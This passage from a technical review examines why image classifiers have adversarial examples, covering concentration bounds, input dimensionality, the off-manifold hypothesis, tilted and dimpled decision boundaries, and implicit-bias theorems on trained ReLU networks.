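This version is from *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, which corrects a typo in the original statement. With $U=1$ and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. The same formula applies to ℓ∞ budgets but is nearly useless there, because at 8/255 it gives a negative number even when $U=1$.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, also assume that the classifier makes some errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* summarises their result as showing that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data distribution is concentrated enough. Their examples of such distributions include the uniform distribution over the cube and Lévy families, which are sequences of distributions that become more concentrated as the dimension grows.

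Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, studies convolutional networks before training, so the randomness is in the network's weights instead of the data. The input has $d$ channels at each position, as a colour photograph has three. Daniely proves that for any fixed input, there is very probably a change that reverses the sign of the network's output and is at most on the order of 1/√$d$ of the input's length. One version of the result covers ReLU networks of fixed depth whose layers have enough channels. Another allows any later layers but requires activation functions that are symmetric about zero, unlike the ReLU.

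In the second version, with 10,000 channels, at least 90% of random networks can be made to change their answer by altering the input by no more than about a tenth of its length. With the three channels of a photograph, the bound guarantees nothing. In a fully connected network, however, every colour value counts as a channel. The theorem shows that this kind of instability requires neither training nor any property of photographs. It does not cover trained networks, which are the ones that classify accurately.

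### How concentrated photographs are

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends heavily on $U$. Suppose the CIFAR-10 images of one class used only half the range of each colour value and filled that region evenly. The region would occupy $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U$ would be $2^{3072}$. The theorem would then give no guarantee for ε below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random pixels.

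*The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy. For each class in three image datasets, it used the volume of a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. In a set of vegetable seed photographs, the average class occupied a volume of about $e^{-0.80n}$ at 32 × 32 pixels and $e^{-2.91n}$ at 96 × 96, where $n$ is the number of colour values. At those volumes, the theorem applies only when the typical change per colour value reaches about half the full brightness range at 32 × 32, and 96% of it at 96 × 96. Successful attacks typically need changes of 1% of the range or less.

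These estimates are rough. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers expanded to 30,000 by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. A box around so few originals is probably too small. But the theorem would be informative about real attacks only if the estimated volume at 32 × 32 were too small by a factor of more than $10^{1000}$.

According to a theorem by Pal and colleagues that the study uses, a robust classifier can exist only if some class is confined to an exponentially small volume. Small volume alone is not enough, because the classes might still lie close together, but a robust classifier does exist if such classes are far enough apart. The study could not test separation for the full distributions of its images.

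Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. Where the gap is more than twice the budget, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest image in the dataset withstands any allowed change to those images. Overlap between the classes therefore does not explain why networks fail on the images in these datasets. However, this classifier may do badly on new images, so a useful robust classifier may still be hard to learn.

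### Resolution and vulnerability

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* found that higher resolution goes with greater vulnerability, although its measurements undercut the theorems. The researchers shrank large images to four sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subject. At each size they trained 16 classifiers, pairing each of four designs with ordinary training and with each of three defences. They then measured how large a change was needed to fool each classifier on 90% of the images it had got right.

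The table gives results for the most robust classifier at the smallest and largest sizes. Food-30 has images of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB has images from ten image generators, and the classifier must identify which generator made each image. The study reports mean squared changes, which are converted here to brightness levels and ℓ2 lengths.

| Dataset | Pixels per side | Typical change per colour value | ℓ2 length of the change |
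|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 64 | 4.5 levels | 1.97 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 1.9 levels | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 2.2 levels | 0.93 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | 0.4 levels | 1.22 |

The change to each colour value shrinks, so attacks become harder to see. But the total length of the change grows, so whether attacks get easier depends on the measure of distance.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel and proved that the best achievable robustness in ℓ2 grows in proportion to the image's side length. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side would therefore increase it by a factor of 6.25, with the same change per pixel. The lengths in the table grow by factors of only 2.6 and 1.3. However, larger photographs contain new detail as well as more pixels, so the slower growth could come from the images or from the networks.

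Ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the digit images were enlarged, although the theorem shows that they did not have to. After adversarial training, robustness grew roughly in proportion to image size, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class, which lowers $U$.

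### Errors that must be near and errors that are near

A bound on the best possible classifier explains a real classifier's failures only if the real one comes close to the bound. Image networks fall well short of it, unlike the networks trained on spheres. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that any classifier can be made to change its answer on at least a quarter of images by altering each image by at most 10% of its norm. Changes of 0.02%, 500 times smaller, were enough for an ordinary Wide ResNet, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The estimated bound may overstate how robust a classifier can be, but Fawzi and colleagues also see room for more robust classifiers.

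Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST without assuming a generator. They constructed a set of errors by cutting the space of images with a flat boundary, placed far out along the direction in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of digits, and the average distance to it was 6.59. A real convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't require errors to be as close as that network's. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that the bound for spheres probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

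A sphere varies equally in every direction, while digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in many others. Gilmer and colleagues also placed a flat boundary across a direction in which digits barely vary. It cut off only 0.01% of them, a hundredth as many as the other boundary, but the average distance to the errors was just 0.084.

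## Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

Directions in which natural images hardly vary are central to a popular explanation of adversarial examples, which has four parts:

1. Natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold.
2. Training constrains the classifier only on that surface.
3. Adversarial perturbations point away from the surface.
4. The classifier fails there because it had no training images from there.

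The first part has reasonable support. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the number of dimensions by three methods. They got between 9 and 32 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and between 13 and 38 out of 784 for MNIST. For ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, the estimates barely changed as the image size increased from 64 to 320 pixels per side, although the number of colour values rose from 12,288 to 307,200.

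They also tested the effect of unused dimensions by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. The border is the same in every image, so it leaves the distances between digits unchanged, and the network cannot learn from the training images how to respond to changes in it. As the border widened, the length of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network fell and then levelled off. This is good evidence that unconstrained directions add to a network's vulnerability, but it does not show how much they contribute when there is no border.

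### Splitting a perturbation in two

Close to any one image, a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions is nearly flat, and $d$ directions at right angles to one another describe it. If these directions have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix $T$, a perturbation $\delta$ splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\delta_\parallel = TT^\top\delta,\qquad \delta_\perp = \delta-\delta_\parallel,\qquad \|\delta\|^2=\|\delta_\parallel\|^2+\|\delta_\perp\|^2.$$

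Suppose images had only three pixels and natural images differed only in overall brightness. The data manifold would be the line on which all three pixels are equal. Raising the first pixel by 0.3 would be the same as adding 0.1 to every pixel, which stays on the line, and then adding (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which leaves it. These two changes have lengths of about 0.17 and 0.24.

Finding $T$ is difficult. Researchers who generate their own images know the settings that produced each one, so they can search for the settings whose image is closest to the attacked image. The distance between those two images is the length of the perpendicular part. For other datasets, researchers can roughly approximate the surface with the flat space through an image and its nearest neighbours.

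A third way to separate directions along the manifold from directions off it is to use a generative model. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes small random changes to a generator's internal code and finds the directions in which the resulting images vary most. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns how to move a noisy image towards more probable ones. The two kinds of direction can be distinguished by how this movement changes from point to point. Both methods are meant for tasks such as editing and blending images, but they could also be used to split an adversarial perturbation into parts along and off the manifold.

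### Attacks on letters with a known surface

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They built the FONTS dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers determine the transformation, so the manifold for one letter in one typeface has six dimensions within a 784-dimensional pixel space. They attacked small convolutional networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, so no pixel could change by more than that amount, and stopped each attack as soon as the network's prediction changed.

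For almost every attacked letter, the nearest image on the surface was the original, so the perturbation was almost entirely perpendicular to the surface. The same was true on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, with the surface approximated using 50 nearest neighbours.

Stutz and colleagues explain this by noting that a well-trained network has a loss close to zero on natural images. If the loss is constant on the surface around an image, it has no slope along the surface. Its gradient must then be perpendicular to the surface, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the surface at a right angle.

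However, random noise would give nearly the same measurements. On average, a random perturbation in $D$ dimensions has $d/D$ of its squared length along a $d$-dimensional surface. For FONTS this is 6/784, or 0.8%, so the perpendicular part has 99.6% of the perturbation's length. With 50 neighbours on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%. Stutz and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial examples with unmodified images and with adversarial examples made to stay on the surface. These comparisons show that ordinary attacks leave the surface, but showing that the attacks are unusually perpendicular to it would require a comparison with random noise.

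The search on FONTS also kept the letter and typeface fixed, so it could not show whether an attack had moved an image towards the surface of another letter.

### Errors on the surface

An attack can also change an image without leaving the data manifold. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues did this by adjusting the transformation settings. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces), they trained a separate generative model for each class, to keep the true label the same. Each model turned an image into a short list of numbers and back, and the attack changed each number by up to 0.3.

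The resulting changes had a visible meaning, such as a missing tail on a handwritten 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. These on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

On-manifold adversarial examples also behaved like ordinary test errors. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, since such images could also turn up in a test set. Training on these examples reduced the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images.

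The success rate of ordinary attacks, by contrast, barely changed as more training data lowered the test error, and it stayed near 100% against fully connected networks. The networks became more accurate without becoming less robust, which Stutz and colleagues take as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The evidence only covers adding data to a fixed training method, and they accept that different methods can balance the two differently. On FONTS, for example, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

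The experiment with two spheres had already produced on-manifold errors in a network with no observed test errors, but people cannot interpret those inputs. Kindermans and Staats used images that people can judge, each showing a curve on a 60 × 60 pixel grid, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million different images reached 98.75% accuracy.

A pixel attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The researchers then attacked the numbers that generate the curve and recomputed the true label after each change. Even the most effective of nine attack sizes left accuracy at 94.8%. The remaining errors tended to be on curves near the true boundary between the classes, which people also find hard to classify.

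### Training beyond the surface

If the classifier fails because it has no training images off the surface, adding such images should help. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on curves with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. This raised accuracy under the pixel attack of length 0.15 from 12.86% to 92.84%.

The amount of noise matters. In any one direction, this noise moves an image by more than 0.15 about 3% of the time, so training includes shifts as large as the attack's. If the noise had a total length of 0.15 instead, its standard deviation in each direction would be only 0.0025. The attacked image would then be 60 standard deviations away, and training would never come close to it. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on noise the size of an attack gives almost no protection.

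The experiment supports the off-manifold account because it changes the suspected cause directly. But strong noise also hides faint patterns, so the noise could work by stopping the network from relying on non-robust features. Kindermans and Staats say their results do not contradict that explanation.

Training with noise did not remove every failure. Attacks on the noise-trained network changed visibly meaningful parts of the curve, but most of their power still came from the perpendicular part, even though training had covered those directions. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel reduced the network's accuracy to 88.52%. Similar training has helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on these curves.

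### A study that favours on-manifold attacks

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of its methods changes an image through the internal code of a generative model, as Stutz and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy under that attack and under an ordinary pixel attack. "On-manifold" training means adversarial training on images from the generative attack.

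| Dataset | Training | Pixel attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | On-manifold | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |
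| ImageNet | On-manifold | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Against ordinarily trained networks, the generative attack was stronger than pixel attacks only on CIFAR-10. It was far stronger against adversarially trained networks, but those had been trained against pixel attacks, not generative ones.

The two attacks also limit different things. The generative attack limits the change to the internal code, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the change to the image can be large. A higher success rate therefore does not mean that errors on the surface are closer to the original image. Some errors may also come from the generator, because the classifier could mislabel an imperfect reconstruction before the attack changes anything.

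Their second method limits the length of the perturbation, so it gives a fairer comparison. For each CIFAR-10 class, they found the directions in which its training images vary most and least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when they confined an attack to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% when they confined it to the 500 directions of least variation. An unrestricted attack reduced its accuracy to 5.27%.

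Staying within these 500 directions is a much looser definition of "on-manifold" than the one Stutz and colleagues use. Because the surface curves, it can extend in hundreds of directions over the whole dataset but in far fewer around any one image. If it has about 30 dimensions around a given photograph, a random mixture of the 500 directions has at most 6% of its squared length along the surface. Most attacks within the 500 directions could therefore leave the surface almost at a right angle.

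The studies also measured different things. Stutz and colleagues measured where unconstrained attacks end up relative to the data manifold, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured how well attacks work when constrained to stay on it. They largely agree about where unconstrained attacks end up. In a theoretical model with normally distributed classes, Xiao and colleagues find that these attacks concentrate on the directions in which the data vary least.

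Their table also supports treating the two kinds of failure as distinct. Adversarial training on MNIST protected well against pixel attacks but little against generative ones. On-manifold training protected well against generative attacks but little against pixel ones. A network trained on both kinds of attack kept about 96% accuracy under each. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that on-manifold training did not affect robustness to ordinary attacks.

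### The surface for real photographs

Nobody knows the true manifold of natural photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and image compression also alter images, which makes it hard to say whether a slightly altered photograph is still natural. If camera noise typically shifts each colour value by two brightness levels, a CIFAR-10 image would lie about 0.43 from any thin, noise-free surface, which is nearly the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Ordinary training images would then be almost as far off the surface as attacked ones.

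Generative models only approximate the data manifold. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples that Stutz and colleagues produced were not very realistic. When they used one generator for all classes instead of one per class, some attacks also changed the true label. Several defences used generative models to move attacked images back to the manifold, and attackers defeated them. Kindermans and Staats blame these failures on the difficulty of learning the manifold accurately, not on the off-manifold idea itself.

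*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that earlier studies claiming adversarial examples leave the data manifold, including one by Stutz and colleagues, relied on synthetic data and small datasets. The clearest measurements still come from artificial letters and curves, because researchers generated this data themselves and therefore know its manifold.

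### Why leaving the surface is not enough

Leaving the surface cannot by itself cause the failure, because random noise leaves it too. If the surface for CIFAR-10 has 32 dimensions, about 99% of a random perturbation's squared length is perpendicular to it. Yet Sutton and colleagues found that random noise the size of an attack almost never changes the classifier's answer, even though the classifier had no training images in most of those directions.

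*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports that reducing the number of dimensions has not made networks as robust as would be expected if the unused directions were the main cause of their vulnerability. The paper suggests defining off-manifold directions as those with low variance, whether or not they are useful. For example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less but helps classify these difficult cases. Under this definition, the training data do contain information about off-manifold directions, and a classifier may need it.

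Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment also suggests that adversarial perturbations lie at least partly in directions in which natural images vary. Networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples learned to recognise ordinary photographs. If natural images did not vary in some direction, a linear classifier's weight in that direction could not help to tell them apart. On a curved surface, the same direction can be perpendicular to the surface at one image and run along it at another. A faint cat texture might therefore take a photograph of a dog off the surface and still help a network to recognise cats.

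Transfer between networks is another problem for the off-manifold account. If training does not constrain networks off the surface, there is no obvious reason for two of them to make the same mistakes there. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that they do not, so it treats the off-manifold part of a perturbation as specific to one network and tries to suppress it, for example by resizing the image. Some of Stutz and colleagues' results fit this assumption. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attacks that succeeded at least 80% of the time on one network sometimes succeeded 10% of the time or less on another. But most of Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred. The off-manifold account would therefore have to explain why separately trained networks have boundaries close to the data in the same few perpendicular directions.

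## Why decision boundaries pass close to the data

The off-manifold account has to explain why the decision boundary runs close to the data surface, since training on natural images would allow it to pass much further away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress that a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it, so an attacker has many directions in which to look for errors. The number of directions does not explain why the boundary would be close in any of them.

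### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that a boundary can separate the classes well and still lie almost flat against the data. Suppose each input has two values. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second is always 0. A classifier predicts the class from the sign of

$$x_1 + w\,x_2.$$

The weight $w$ has no effect on accuracy, because $x_2$ is 0 for every input. But the distance from each class average to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which falls from 1 when $w=0$ to about 0.01 when $w=100$. When $w$ is large, an attacker can therefore change the answer by moving $x_2$ very slightly.

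The same happens if $x_2$ varies a little. If its standard deviation is 0.001 and it is unrelated to the class, raising $w$ from 0 to 100 increases the error rate from about 0.04% to 0.08% but still brings the boundary 100 times closer to the data.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. In this example, the angle is 89.4° when $w=100$. For normally distributed data, they calculate how many answers change as the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data barely vary. If the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the original boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers.

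### Why training would tilt a boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to overfitting. They returned to their images with a black or white right half, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of the images with random pixels. When they trained a support vector machine with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, its decision boundary tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every corrupted image, but its boundary tilted by 87° and barely visible, noise-like changes made it fail. Nakkiran later found a similar effect when a ResNet-18 memorised wrong labels on black and white images.

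On handwritten threes and sevens, weakening the regularisation in seven steps increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate tilts. The most weakly regularised classifiers put much of their weight on directions in which the training images vary little, but none on directions in which they don't vary, which cannot help fit those images.

Some tilt improves accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' two-input example, the score $x_1+20x_2$ is fragile but has the best possible accuracy. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this kind of tilt from the excess tilt that comes with overfitting, and hypothesise that the excess causes adversarial examples in deep networks. The relabelling experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because it shows that networks also use fragile patterns that help classify new photographs.

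Regularisation also has to penalise sensitivity to changes in the original input. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that the data varied equally in every direction, a regularised classifier had only 1.5% test error, but changes of about $10^{-18}$ in the original pixels could make it misclassify an image. This happened because the penalty limited the weights on the rescaled inputs rather than the effect of changing a pixel. Penalties on the weights of a deep network's later layers may fail for the same reason.

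*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt. The gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it would point along the data surface, and adversarial perturbations would look more meaningful. This would also explain the paper's finding that adversarial examples were closer to the estimated surface when training used stronger attacks.

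### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a curved version of this idea in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (revised 2022). In their experiment, points standing for images lay on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, in clusters of two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The network's decision boundary lay almost parallel to the sheet, just below the clusters of one class and just above those of the other, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

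In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves quickly towards the data surface, because training keeps pulling it towards the examples on its wrong side. In the slower dimpling phase, it bends slightly around the examples to get their labels right. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply with height above or below the surface. For example, if the score changes by 250 for each unit of height, a dimple 0.02 deep gives a confident score of 5. An attacker then has to move the image only 0.02 perpendicular to the surface to reach the boundary, even if the nearest cluster of the other class is far away.

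This is an intuitive argument, not a proof. Every image on a flat sheet has the same height, so a network unit's weight on height adds the same amount to its input for every image. That weight acts like a bias term and cannot separate the classes by itself. The argument therefore does not explain why training would produce a steep vertical slope rather than a gentle one.

The experiments support parts of the model. Two-layer networks showed both phases clearly when trained on data lying on a line in a plane, and on a plane in three dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the clinging phase, but distance alone is not enough to determine whether the boundary runs parallel to the data surface or cuts across it nearby.

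Shamir and colleagues also approximated the surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. They compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to the surface. The last column of the table gives the factor by which confinement would be expected to lengthen the perturbation if the score were linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction. For a $k$-dimensional surface in $n$ dimensions, this factor is $\sqrt{n/k}$.

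| Dataset | Surface dimensions | Length of on-surface attack, relative to unrestricted | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks confined to directions off the surface had to be only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. The boundary is therefore much closer in those directions than along the surface, as the model predicts. But far more directions lead off the surface than along it, and the difference in distance was larger than this imbalance would produce by chance only on CIFAR-10.

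The approximated surfaces are also too imprecise for such small distances. On CIFAR-10, the average unrestricted attack was about 0.3 long, while the average reconstruction was 7.88 from its original image. Even the reported mean squared error of 0.0001 would imply a distance of about 0.55. The autoencoder's surface may therefore be oriented differently from the real one at the image.

### Noise-like perturbations and deeper dimples

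Shamir and colleagues argue that perturbations look like noise because the nearest boundary lies straight above or below the image, off the surface on which real images lie, so an attacker has no reason to move towards real images of the other class. When they isolated the small part of a perturbation that lay along the surface, it was often meaningful. In an 8 that the network then classified as a 2, it opened the two loops, and in a plane classified as a ship, it coloured the grass blue.

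Some of the noise-like appearance of adversarial perturbations comes from the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attack typically changes every pixel by the same amount, so faint effects in the background become as strong as those on the object. With an ℓ2 budget, perturbations tend to follow the object's outline.

On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. It adds correctly labelled images on the far side of the old boundary, so the boundary has to move further away. The boundary must then bend more sharply, which makes training harder and can reduce accuracy. Adversarial training also changes the gradient's direction. On CIFAR-10, if the boundary were about 0.3 away off the surface and 1.87 away along it, the gradient would be at 81° to the surface. If adversarial training increased the first distance to 1.5 and left the second unchanged, the angle would fall to 51°, and perturbations would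 contain more visible structure.

In the explanation based on non-robust features, adversarial training makes the network rely on different cues. Shamir and colleagues instead expect the boundaries before and after adversarial training to be similar apart from the depth of their dimples. The sharper bends they expect are hard to reconcile with measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and by Paiton and colleagues, who found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. But those measurements cover only the region close to each image, and the boundary could still bend more sharply between images.

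### The relabelling experiment as geometry

Shamir and colleagues reinterpret Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment using two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose the original images lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes below the cats at height −1 and above the guacamole at height +1. The network classifies anything above the boundary as a cat.

The attack moves the cat pictures down to −2 and the guacamole pictures up to +2, and the researchers swap the labels. A second network trained on these images must put its boundary above the cat pictures at −2, now labeled "guacamole", and below the guacamole pictures at +2, now labeled "cat". If its boundary again stays 1 away from each training image, it passes at −1 where the cats are and at +1 where the guacamole is. This is the same boundary as the first network's, so the second network classifies the original images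 correctly.

The argument depends on the clinging phase, because the second network recovers the correct labels only if its boundary follows the training images closely. A flat boundary at height 0 would fit the relabelled images perfectly and stay further from them, but the original images would lie exactly on it.

Shamir and colleagues' account, like Wallace's distillation account, explains how the second network can copy the first network's boundary without seeing correctly labelled pictures. They regard it as compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with directions off the surface. But their illustration has only one such direction, while photographs have thousands. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also crossed the first network's boundary, yet networks trained on them did not learn the correct classes. To explain this, the model would need to specify which of the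 perpendicular directions networks share. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem.

### Robust networks that training does not find

Several theorems replace the picture of a clinging boundary with a calculation of where training ends. They rely on implicit bias, the preference of a training method for some solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. For two-layer ReLU networks, Haldar and colleagues use a result by Lyu and Li (2020). It assumes logistic or exponential loss, training by gradient descent in small steps, some smoothness conditions, and a loss that at some point falls below $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. The weights $\theta$ then keep growing, but their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for

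$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score. Training therefore favours small weights for a given score, which is not the same as keeping the boundary far from the images.

Two papers use this bias to show that training can produce non-robust networks even when robust ones exist: *Gradient methods provably converge to non-robust networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023). Frei and colleagues assume that the data form clusters whose centres are long vectors nearly at right angles to one another.

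In a simpler case, suppose 100 cluster centres have length 100 and lie exactly at right angles to each other, with half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. A linear classifier can use the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each centre's score then has the correct sign and a magnitude of 10,000. But the weight vector has length 1,000, so each centre is only 10 from the boundary. The attacker can cross it by making a small move along all 100 centres at once.

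A ReLU network can be much more robust if it has one unit per cluster, active only when the input's dot product with that cluster's centre exceeds 5,000. This network classifies every centre correctly after any change shorter than 50. The theorem implies that a trained network is vulnerable to shorter changes, of length on the order of the centre's length divided by the square root of the number of clusters.

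In their later work on inseparable data, Haldar and colleagues object that these perturbations are about as large as the signal, so people would notice them. They also cite Min and Vidal (2024), who found that the implicit bias can lead to more robust solutions with a different activation function. The theorems therefore show that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists, but not that this failure explains the tiny perturbations that fool classifiers on photographs.

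### Weights in directions the data do not use

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study a two-layer ReLU network trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to a unit's first-layer weights. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular component of the weights keeps its random starting value. It doesn't affect the network's output on the data, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving an input off the subspace.

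Melamed and colleagues' bound on the length of the perturbation is proportional to the network's score times $\sqrt{D/g}$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $g$ is the number perpendicular to the data. The square root is close to 1 when almost all dimensions are perpendicular. The result assumes large starting weights and "lazy" training, in which the weights stay near their starting values.

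Haldar and colleagues argue that this vulnerability disappears if training continues to convergence, because the useful weights grow without limit while the leftover weights stay fixed, so the leftover share shrinks towards zero. They accept that the vulnerability can still matter in practice, where training stops earlier. The theorem also doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks with different random starting weights have different leftover weights.

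Their own dimension-gap theorem does not depend on the starting weights. It assumes the following:

- There are $k$ clusters, each with one label. Their centres have length $\sqrt d$ in a $d$-dimensional space and are nearly at right angles.
- The data are embedded in $D$ dimensions without changing the distances within a cluster, and $g = D-d$ is the dimension gap.
- Each cluster also receives its own random shift in the larger space, with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction.
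- Individual examples stay close to their cluster's centre, and a two-layer ReLU network trains to convergence.

With high probability, the network classifies new examples correctly but has an off-manifold adversarial perturbation $z_\perp$ with

$$\|z_\perp\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right),$$

where $c$ is the share of clusters that carry the less common label.

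If $\tau^2$ is proportional to $d/D$, the ℓ2 bound levels off as the gap $g$ grows, while the ℓ∞ bound falls to zero. Raising $g$ from 3,000 to 300,000 with $d$ fixed cuts the ℓ∞ bound by a factor of about eight. The falling ℓ∞ bound matches the trend in Haldar and colleagues' experiments. For example, ResNet18s that classified photographs as dogs or churches with 99% accuracy became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as the images grew from 64 to 320 pixels per side.

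The theorem depends on the random shifts. Each cluster has a fixed label, so its shift is a clue to that label, and the attack moves along the sum of the shifts, each multiplied by its cluster's label. This closely resembles the use of a non-robust feature, although Haldar and colleagues describe the perpendicular weights as extra bias terms that carry none of the original signal. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the clue disappears and the bounds become useless.

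The direction of attack depends on the data rather than the starting weights, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on the same data. It would also explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on separate samples, if those samples share the same shifts.

Real photographs are far from meeting these assumptions, however. Even with two clusters, one assumption requires $g\tau^2$ to exceed about 2,900, and another limits $D\tau^2$ to the order of $d$. Together, they require $d$ to be in the thousands unless the unstated constants are very small. Haldar and colleagues estimate that $d$ is between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10.

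### Slow learning in low-variance directions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), the published version of their work on inseparable data, Haldar, Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary training often stops too early. Their theory covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, with each class spread evenly over a high-dimensional box. The boxes overlap in the high-variance ("on-manifold") directions but are separate in the low-variance ones, so a classifier must use the low-variance directions to avoid all mistakes.

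In their comparison of birds and insects, the score could be wing length plus $w$ times a beak feature that is +0.5 for birds and −0.5 for insects. A bird with a wing-length value of −0.4 then gets a positive score only if $w$ exceeds 0.8. At $w=1$, the trained classifier labels this bird correctly, but the bird is only 0.07 from the boundary. At $w=5$, the distance is 0.41.

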